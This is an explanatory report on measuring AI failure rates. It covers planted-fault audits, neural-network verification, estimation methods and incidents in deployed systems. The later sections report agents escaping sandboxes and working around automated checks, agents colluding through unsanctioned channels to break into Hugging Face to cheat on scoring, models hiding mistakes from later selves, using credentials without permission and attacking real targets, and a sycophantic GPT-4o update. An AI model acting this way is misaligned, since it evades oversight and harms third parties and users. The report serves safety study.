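| 22% (hardest models) | 25% | 8% |

At the lowest detection rate, an empty search reduces the probability of a fault only from 30% to 25%. To reduce it to 1%, the search would need to detect 97.6% of such faults. To show that detection rate with 95% confidence, the search would have to detect all of about 126 different planted faults, drawn at random from the kind that matters, but AuditBench has only 14 behaviours.

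Repeating the same search may not help much. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a system has a fault. If each search has an independent 50% chance of finding it, five empty searches reduce the 30% to about 1%. But if the search can find only half of all possible faults, and always finds those, one empty search reduces the 30% to 18% and four more leave it there. AuditBench's results fall between these extremes. Chat alone found the animal-welfare behaviour almost every time, but in one group of models it found a bias against AI regulation in only one run of 16. Other tools found that bias in up to 15 of 16. A tester is therefore likely to learn more from a different kind of search than from repeating the same one.

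The calculation gives the chance that a fault exists, not how often it causes a failure. That can be an advantage, because a justified belief that a fault is absent applies to any number of uses, as Rushby and colleagues argue for aircraft software. But the remaining 8% could be a fault that affects one use in 100 or one in 10 million, and these are unlikely to be equally easy to find. In AuditBench, the investigator needed only chat to reliably find behaviours such as flattery, which appear in many ordinary replies. When Anthropic had an agent build tests for specified behaviours, the agent failed mostly on the subtle or rare ones. An assessor concerned about very rare failures should therefore use a lower detection rate than the average for all planted faults. For a deliberately hidden cryptographic trigger, the rate would be practically zero.

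### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Researchers have good reason to use planted faults, because they know the right answer. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that with natural misalignment, researchers often don't know the truth, and other factors are hard to control. Researchers can't calculate what share of the faults a search found unless they know how many there were.

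Planted faults can also be realistic. One of the ten behaviours used to test Bloom was self-promotion. Bloom couldn't distinguish the altered model from the ordinary one, and when the researchers read the transcripts, they found the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. Some other planted faults arise less directly. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of examples begins to misbehave much more broadly, including in situations unlike those in its training.

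The main objection to planting faults is that it can leave traces. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of its internal activity, which may make the fault easier to find than one that developed gradually during ordinary training. Software engineers plant faults in the program they want to assess, but a developer who plants one in a language model has to retrain a copy, which may differ from the original in ways that help the auditor.

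The person who plants a fault can also unintentionally affect how hard it is to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studied models with planted biases in clinical settings. Models that tended to state their bias openly were also the ones whose bias an auditor found more often by questioning them, with a correlation of 0.79. AuditBench's detection rates of 51.3% and 22.2% are for the same 14 behaviours planted in different ways, so the planting method alone can more than double the detection rate.

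On balance, surprising natural faults are probably detected less often than the faults in auditing games, even when the model isn't hiding them. A researcher has already imagined the faults in an auditing game, so another researcher, or a model trained on similar reading, may well imagine them too. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 escaped notice because nobody had thought to look for it, although the model had no special training to conceal it. It isn't clear that natural faults in general are harder to find, since AuditBench's models did have such training.

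Without better evidence, the 22% from the hardest group is a more cautious figure for a release decision than the 58% from the best tools, although the detection rate for natural faults could be even lower. Developers could get better evidence by testing their searches on older models whose natural faults users have since discovered, with investigators, human or model, who had never heard of those faults. Such a test would still favour faults common enough for users to notice and report, so the detection rate for a one-in-10-million failure would remain unknown.

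## Proofs and estimates from a model's internals

When a search finds no failure, the tester can't tell whether the system is safe or the search missed something. A proof covers every input in a defined set, including ones nobody has thought of. If an engineer proves that an autopilot never orders a steep climb at any speed between 100 and 300 knots, the rate of that failure within that range is zero for any mix of speeds and any number of flights.

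Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write such a claim as:

for every x in X, ψ(f(x))

Here f is the network, X is the set of allowed inputs, and ψ is the property that every output must have. A verification tool looks for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lacks the property. It may find one, prove that none exists, or stop without an answer.

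### Bounds in a two-neuron network

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Its two neurons compute:

y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂

Each neuron then applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and the network adds the two results to get its output, z. Suppose an engineer has to prove that z never exceeds 2.5.

The method that needs the least computation, interval bound propagation, computes each neuron's range separately. Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron passes on at most 2, and z is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. The neurons share their inputs, so y₁ and y₂ cannot both reach 2 at once, because y₁ reaches 2 only if x₂ is 1 and y₂ reaches 2 only if x₂ is −1.

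A better method keeps track of the inputs by putting a straight line above each ReLU. If y lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then:

ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

For these neurons the line is y/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives z ≤ (y₁ + y₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2, so z is at most 3. This bound is closer, but still above 2.5.

The engineer can finish the proof by splitting the problem into cases. If y₁ and y₂ are both positive, z equals 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, z equals the positive one, which is at most 2. If neither is positive, z is zero. The output therefore never exceeds 2, so the claim is true.

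Two neurons give four cases, and 300 could give 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Tools avoid most of this work by splitting only where the bounds are too loose. But the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast in every case. Bounds also get looser with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for some of the intermediate steps in networks that read handwritten digits, the final bounds moved by up to 5.6 in one network and 792 in a deeper one.

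### The scale that tools have reached

Researchers compare verification tools in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for networks of very different sizes:

| Network | Weights | What a tool tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The controller keeps a modelled drone stable |
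| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's rewordings gets the right label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turn advice follows set rules over ranges of aircraft states |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | A picture's label survives changes of up to 1/255 in every colour value |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | A picture's label survives small changes to one or more pixels |

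The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%) of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That rate applies only to problems chosen for a competition with time limits. For example, the team that supplied the two vision transformers made them shallow and narrow because ordinary ones are hard to verify. Language models are also transformers, and the Llama model in AuditBench has about 900,000 times as many weights as the larger vision transformer.

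Proofs are hard to get even for classifiers trained to be easy to verify. One such network labelled 83.5% of test pictures correctly, but a verification tool could prove for only 66.0% that small changes to the picture would not alter the label. Another network, trained for changes four times as large, labelled 57.2% correctly, and the tool could prove for 35.5% that those larger changes would not alter the label. Across six networks of this kind, the tool left 2,994 of 60,000 problems undecided after 1,000 seconds on each.

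The tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but a running network rounds its numbers, and this can change the answer in borderline cases. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, an assessor has to allow for mistakes in the tool. By Bishop and colleagues' worst-case formula, someone who is 99.9% sure that a proof is correct can claim only that the next use has at most a one in 1,000 chance of failure.

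### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's weights, so it works for much larger classifiers. The tester adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the classifier on each copy, and takes the most common label. Since a slightly different picture produces much the same set of noisy copies, the most common label can't change abruptly.

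Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter (2019) proved how far the picture can move before the label might change:

radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is a lower limit on the winning label's probability, and p_B is an upper limit on the runner-up's. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, the two positions are 2.33 and −2.33, and the radius is about 1.16.

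The radius is a straight-line distance that combines the changes to all the colour values, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. In a small picture with 3,072 colour values, a radius of 1.16 allows every value to change by about 2% of the scale, or one value to change by the full scale.

The tester has to estimate p_A and p_B by sampling, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, p_A is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence by the 3/n rule, and the radius is about 1.37. With a million copies, all given the same label, the radius rises only to 2.26. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the picture harder to classify. The guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies, so it doesn't hold if a developer deploys the original classifier without the noise.

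### Why nearby inputs are the wrong set for a chatbot

Guarantees that small input changes won't change the output suit images, because a few altered pixels shouldn't change what a stop sign means. In text, a small change often should change the answer. "Can I take 5 mg?" and "Can I take 50 mg?" differ by one character, and a chatbot that must treat them alike could be dangerous. Conversely, two requests with the same meaning may share hardly any words. A robustness proof also doesn't show that the original answer was right, so a chatbot could be provably robust and still recommend the same lethal dose for every similar question.

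Researchers try to get round this for the competition's sentence classifier by rewording a sentence, converting each version into a list of 30 numbers, and drawing the smallest box that contains them all. A tool then tries to prove that the classifier labels every point in the box correctly. But the proof doesn't cover the separate language model that produces the numbers, and a rewording that nobody included may fall outside the box.

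For a large language model, it's easier to prove that a failure rate is high than to prove that it's low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) treats all possible replies to one prompt as a tree, with a branch for each possible next fragment of text. The model's probabilities give the chance of following any branch. If a search finds three separate harmful branches with probabilities of 4, 3 and 1 in a million, the chance of a harmful reply is at least 8 in a million.

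This lower limit doesn't depend on a sample being representative, though it does depend on the grader that labels replies as harmful. Once a reply becomes harmful, every continuation of it counts as harmful too. An upper limit is much harder to prove, because a reply with a harmless opening can still turn harmful later. To prove a limit of one in a million, the tester would have to check harmless replies that together account for 99.9999% of the probability. Nazeri and colleagues instead get their upper limit from ordinary sampling. Both limits apply to one prompt at a time.

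### Writing down what must not happen

A faster tool wouldn't help a developer who can't state what to prove. "The chatbot never causes harm" is not a precise claim like "the output never exceeds 2.5". Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world. A dose that is safe for one patient may kill another. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read a model's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

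A developer can replace people's views of harm with something easier to measure, such as a list of forbidden words or another model's judgement. This measure may match people's views in ordinary cases but fail once a system is trained or instructed to satisfy it. For example, a chatbot that must avoid the word "poison" can still describe a poison without using the word.

The task is easier when safety concerns a whole system. An engineer can require that a car never hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can define exactly what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image. Proving this takes a world model, a mathematical description of how the car, the road and the people on it behave, and the proof may not hold in reality if that description is wrong. In the competition's drone problem, for example, the world model is a small neural network trained to imitate a drone's motion. A proof of stability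 applies to the simulated drone, and may fail for the real one where their motions differ.

### The case for Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose building AI systems with three parts: a world model, a safety specification that describes acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. They argue that tests can't give enough assurance for very capable systems, partly because a system might behave differently when it detects a test. They also note that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation beforehand.

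The proposal is most convincing when the verifier checks an AI system's output, because nobody then has to understand the system itself. Suppose a language model translates an old program into a safer programming language. A verifier could try to prove that the new program gives the same results as the old one for every permitted input, and reject the translation if it can't. Even if the model failed half the time, no wrong translation would be accepted. Finding a proof may be very hard, but Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check one. Their other near-term examples include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

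They also discuss the main objections. One is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough, especially where people are involved. Their first reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan of n steps that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

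The formula also shows how accurate the world model has to be. For an agent that takes 300 actions per task, a limit of one failure in a million tasks requires ε to be about one in 300 million. To establish that by observation alone, engineers would need about 900 million steps without an error, by the 3/n rule. They would have moved the testing problem from the AI system to the world model. That is still an improvement when the world model comes from well-tested physics, but physics can't predict how a user will act on a chatbot's advice.

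Dalrymple and colleagues suggest considering a set of possible human actions and proving the system safe for all of them. This set is hard to choose. A chatbot may have to refuse almost everything if the set includes a user who misuses accurate information, but without that user the proof doesn't cover a common form of misuse.

Their second reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must have an accurate enough model of the world, so such models must be possible. That is plausible, but the system needs to predict only the results of the plan it chooses, while a safety proof needs a model that holds for every plan the system might choose and that engineers can check.

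They also reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and explicit assumptions are easier to challenge, but some methods assume less than others. Replaying real conversations relies on next month's users resembling last month's, but it doesn't require anyone to specify how those users think.

Another objection is that proofs take too much expert labour. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that AI systems could do much of the work, and the 2026 competition offers some support for this. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. The competition's new format can also express more complicated properties, including ones that involve several networks. These advances make precise claims easier to prove, but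 they don't help define harm.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a model

Most verification tools treat a network as a long list of calculations. Researchers who understand how a model solves a problem might be able to prove more about it with less computation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested this idea on very small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers.

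One way to prove such a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ inputs (about 17 million). With 20 numbers there are about 10³⁶, far too many to run.

Suppose a researcher finds that the model gives most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. The researcher could then prove a minimum accuracy by checking how strongly the model prefers each number to each smaller one, and whether it copies each number correctly. That takes thousands of comparisons instead of millions of runs. But the proof has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out, so it may guarantee an accuracy of only 60% for a model that is right 99% of the time. A more detailed explanation makes the guarantee tighter, but usually makes the proof longer. Gross and colleagues found early evidence that understanding a model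 shortens proofs about it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes using the method in reverse, to judge an explanation by how tight a guarantee it supports.

The main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent pattern accumulated. Suppose an explanation leaves out 1,000 small effects, each of which adds or subtracts 0.01. If they are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.3. A proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives a total of 10. In a network with many layers, these allowances compound until the guarantee is useless.

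Proving that a frontier model's failure rate is below one in a million would require an explanation of its behaviour on all but a millionth of uses, because anything unexplained counts as a possible failure. It would also require formal definitions of the failure and the usage distribution. Gross and colleagues experimented on models with a single layer and none of the other main components of a standard transformer. They suggest that future work might give up worst-case proof and aim for estimates that hold in typical cases.

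### Estimating outputs without running the model

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, is working on estimates of this kind. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs through it. Jacob Hilton, a coauthor, also worked on the activation extrapolation methods for estimating rare outputs.

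For example, suppose a single neuron computes y = 3x₁ + 4x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then y also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The chance that y exceeds 20, which is four standard deviations above the mean, is about one in 32,000. We can calculate this directly from the neuron's weights and the input distribution, whereas estimating it to within 10% by direct sampling would take about 3.2 million draws.

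After the values pass through a ReLU, they no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so Wu and colleagues track a series of numbers called cumulants from layer to layer. The first cumulants are averages, the next measure how values vary together, and later ones measure departures from a bell curve. Tracking more of them takes more computation but makes the estimate more accurate if the network is wide enough.

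They prove that for random networks with a fixed number of layers, their best method reaches a given small error with less computation than sampling. The saving grows in proportion to the network's width, the number of neurons in each layer. The proof covers certain smooth activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. At a width of 256 and with the same computation, the best versions had about 1/1,000 of sampling's squared error with two hidden layers, and 1/100 to 1/10 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling at the most detailed setting.

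Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, the typical error was below 30%, whereas sampling with the same amount of computation would usually produce no such events. The method continued to outperform the alternatives for probabilities down to nearly one in 57 million.

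These errors are averages over many random networks, so they don't give an upper limit on the error for any particular network. The theorems also cover only untrained networks, whose weights are random. Training creates patterns in the weights that can break the assumptions behind the calculation. Wu and colleagues suggest separating what a network has learned from what is still effectively random, and think this may require a record of its training.

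Like researchers working on activation extrapolation, they hope eventually to train models against such estimates, so that a dangerous event becomes rarer even if training never samples it. So far, they have used their estimates to train a network eight neurons wide to imitate a random network 16 neurons wide. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

To estimate a frontier model's failure rate, the method would have to work for a trained transformer that has many layers and generates text one token at a time. It would need a mathematical description of the inputs, but developers have only samples of what users type. It would also have to include the grader, because estimating how often replies are harmful requires a rule for recognising harm. To turn the estimate into an upper bound, researchers would have to show how far the estimate could fall below the true rate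 for that particular model.

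## What deployed systems have shown

Nobody can yet prove a useful limit on how often a whole chatbot or driverless car fails, so the record of systems in use remains the main check on testing. Outsiders can learn most from an incident if they know what the operator had tested, how someone noticed the failure, and how many uses occurred without a failure. Driverless car operators disclose the most, because US regulators require them to report crashes and the companies count every mile driven.

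### A good average and an unforeseen failure

In a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at the driverless taxi company Waymo compared its cars' crash rates over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers. They worked out the human rates from police reports and state mileage figures, and sorted crashes into eleven types. The largest improvement was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer crashes with a reported injury (confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag went off (76% to 98%). No type of crash was significantly more common with Waymo's cars than with human drivers.

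These researchers were assessing their own company's product, but an outside study reached a similar conclusion. The IIHS, which insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers (reported in Streetsblog USA, 2026). Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% below in Los Angeles, but only 35% below in San Francisco. The cars may perform worse there, or police in different cities may differ in which crashes they record.

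The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Human drivers would cause an average of about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles, so a fleet exactly as dangerous would have a 54% chance of causing none. Waymo has since recorded 170 million miles, according to Pulse 2.0's *Waymo*. Over that distance, the same fleet would still have a 16% chance of causing no deaths, and the total is well short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles.

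Waymo also keeps updating its software, so those miles were driven by a series of different programs. On 20 August 2025 it released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and that feature had caused no known problems around school buses. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

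Waymo recalled the software in December and gave its account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with NHTSA, the US car-safety regulator, that covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, about a week after most of the fleet had received the new version. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and every car received corrected software between 5 and 17 November. NHTSA opened its investigation separately, after a media report about a car in Atlanta. Its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one incident from the media and none from Waymo.

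In the recall filing, Waymo doesn't explain which tests the August release had passed. The miles driven before August couldn't have revealed the fault, because the older software didn't behave this way. Crash statistics wouldn't have revealed it either, because no car hit anyone during the illegal passes. A company can therefore have an excellent record on the outcome it measures and still release a new kind of dangerous behaviour.

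No one outside Waymo can calculate how often its cars failed when they met a stopped school bus. The company knew of 12 traffic citations, and the Austin school district counted 19 incidents, but Waymo's recall filing doesn't give the total number of encounters needed to calculate a rate. The filing also omits how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, which Waymo's safety board considered before deciding on the recall.

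When Waymo announced the recall, it said that its software fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service in school districts (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Austin's lawyer had already complained that five of the 19 incidents happened after Waymo sent a reassuring letter on 5 November (Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, because it did not reach the whole fleet until 17 November.

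That explanation doesn't cover an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigators, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while students were boarding. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The investigators haven't yet determined the cause, but testing the repaired software alone would probably have missed this way for the same failure to happen, because it depended on a person's mistake.

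Waymo has filed further recalls since then. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that might enter freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. In some construction-zone cases, the car gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. This resembles the school-bus fault, where a sensible rule about not blocking traffic overrode a more important one.

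### An update that trial users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

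*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the tests OpenAI had run on the update. Automated tests measured its skills and behaviour, and safety tests covered mostly harm by malicious users. An A/B test gave the new version to a small share of real users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The automated results generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it.

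A larger trial would probably not have helped. The A/B test relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. People often prefer a model that agrees with them, so the test was biased towards passing a sycophantic model. The update had also made thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings part of the model's training, so training and testing shared the same weakness. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

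The warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released it anyway because the numbers were favourable, and later called that the wrong decision. It's hard to say how much weight the testers' unease deserved at the time, because OpenAI doesn't report how often they felt the same about harmless updates. If they felt that way about half of them, their unease was weak evidence. The company has since committed to blocking releases on such judgements even when the A/B results look good.

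OpenAI noticed the problem over the first weekend by monitoring use and reading user feedback. Its release process had no grader for this failure, and OpenAI gives no rate for it.

### Agents that kept trying

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods and did things the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI had released it only to some of its own staff. On one task, a user told the model to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but the instructions of the public benchmark called for a public post. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then publishing the result. On another task, an automated check blocked it from recovering other systems' private answers, and it deliberately worked around the check.

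Such restrictions had seemed likely to hold mostly because earlier models gave up when they met them. Short tests have a similar weakness, because a failure that takes an hour of persistence can't appear in a ten-minute test.

OpenAI caught these failures because it had kept the release small and watched it. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that reads a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases, though OpenAI gives no counts. Those situations had prompted the new safeguards, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of failure.

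OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026, the same day it linked its own agents to a break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, had disclosed the attack four days earlier. The agents had been taking a test of how well several models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards it uses in its public products, and intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

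*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which both study AI risk. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through an unsanctioned channel and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of these agents ran on an unreleased research model. They seemed to be looking for information about how the test would be scored, so that they could cheat on it.

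OpenAI had tested the isolated environment beforehand, but the agents combined flaws that nobody had known about. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company also admits that it missed earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was, and the tests resumed after a partial repair. Axios also stresses that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

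The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI had improved the monitors used in its investigation with knowledge of this behaviour, so they might do less well on a failure it doesn't expect.

The failure was concentrated in problems that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These were 198 of the benchmark's 898 problems (22%), and some may have no solution. They made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed on the message board. A tester trying to predict this behaviour would have learned much more from impossible tasks than from a random selection.

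The agents also influenced each other, which undermines the usual statistics of testing. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the total. But Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that were active on the message board once the attack was under way, and over 90% quickly joined in. Testing agents one at a time, however often, would measure only how frequently an agent attacks when it has no contact with others. OpenAI has acknowledged that communication between runs can undermine the assumption that test examples are independent, as Mediafax reported in *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*.

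The outside investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days and relied on data the company supplied. They didn't examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

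### Rates from deliberately harsh tests

A few days later, between 25 and 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran simulated hacking exercises 122 times across seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real targets on the internet, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but the developer refused it. The institute discovered the activity through a security alert, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour, as iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

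Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. They weren't fully independent, because one agent left behind account details that agents in later runs found and used. Only two of the seven models produced the incidents, so the overall rate also depends on how many runs each model received.

Even a precise figure would not estimate how often these models misbehave for ordinary users, because the institute had asked the agents to hack, given them internet access and switched off filters that normally block misuse. It called these conditions "deliberately permissive" (Help Net Security, *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests*, 2026). Changing such conditions can greatly change the result. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure while working on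 the same benchmark. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. A reduction of that size would turn 8% into less than 0.1%, but nobody has measured how much the rate in the institute's exercise would fall under ordinary conditions.

A failure rate can be misleadingly low if it counts runs in which the failure could not have happened. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests and found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation, or about one per 47,000 runs. But the models could reach the internet only in runs where someone had misconfigured the test environment. A more useful rate would divide by the number of those runs, which may be far smaller than 141,006.

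*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the institute's exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. These results make it harder to dismiss the ten runs as a misunderstanding, but the 8% figure is still not a forecast for real use.

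OpenAI published six further cases on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Models had written notes telling their later selves to hide mistakes, used other people's credentials without permission, or uploaded files without asking. All six cases were discovered in training or evaluation, according to Chan (2026) in *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*. OpenAI is equally cautious about these cases, warning that the reports should not be "considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*).

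Mediafax reported that OpenAI's monitor found instructions to conceal errors or misbehaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it checked from GPT-5.6 Sol's training, compared with 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. This drop of about eightfold is a more useful comparison than a count of incidents because both figures have a denominator. However, the figures describe behaviour during training, and some of the drop could be due to different tasks or to concealment that the monitor didn't recognise.

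Tests can prevent an incident by stopping a release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting, so the evidence is less direct than for the other cases. The decision suggests that a developer will act on a poor test result even at commercial cost. But because the model was never released, nobody can compare the test results with its behaviour in real use.

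### What incident records leave out

Incident counts are hard to interpret without the amount of use. If a company reports five incidents one year and ten the next, but use tripled in the meantime, the failure rate fell by a third. Most of the cases above lack a suitable measure of use, though developers could often supply one. OpenAI knows how many messages ChatGPT handled in the last weekend of April 2025, and Waymo could count its cars' encounters with school buses.

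Companies also choose what to disclose. In September 2026, OpenAI admitted that it had not made public an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. A day earlier, outside researchers had described about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The posts stood out because the wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and the same agents might have escaped notice on a busy site.

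Under OpenAI's new framework, any employee can ask the company to investigate an incident and publish it, but the company decides whether to do so. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Chan that the process "remains internal and voluntary". Voluntary disclosure also makes companies hard to compare, because one that searches thoroughly for incidents and publishes everything it finds will look worse than one that does neither.

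Some failures go unnoticed for weeks or for good. OpenAI found one of its six cases 22 days after it happened, and Anthropic found its three only when it went back through old runs. Ordinary users may never learn that a chatbot invented a figure they then put in a report. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes using models to read real conversations for subtle signs that an answer didn't help, including cases where the users didn't realise anything had gone wrong. This can find failures that nobody reports, but it depends on users reacting in some way, and a person who fully believes a false answer may give no sign.

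When two groups look for failures separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how many both missed. Biologists count animals this way. If a company's monitoring finds 20 failures, users report 10, and 5 appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

20 × 10 / 5 = 40

The two lists contain 25 different failures, so about 15 remain unseen. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a failure more likely to be on the other. In practice, both groups tend to find the conspicuous failures, which makes the estimate too low.

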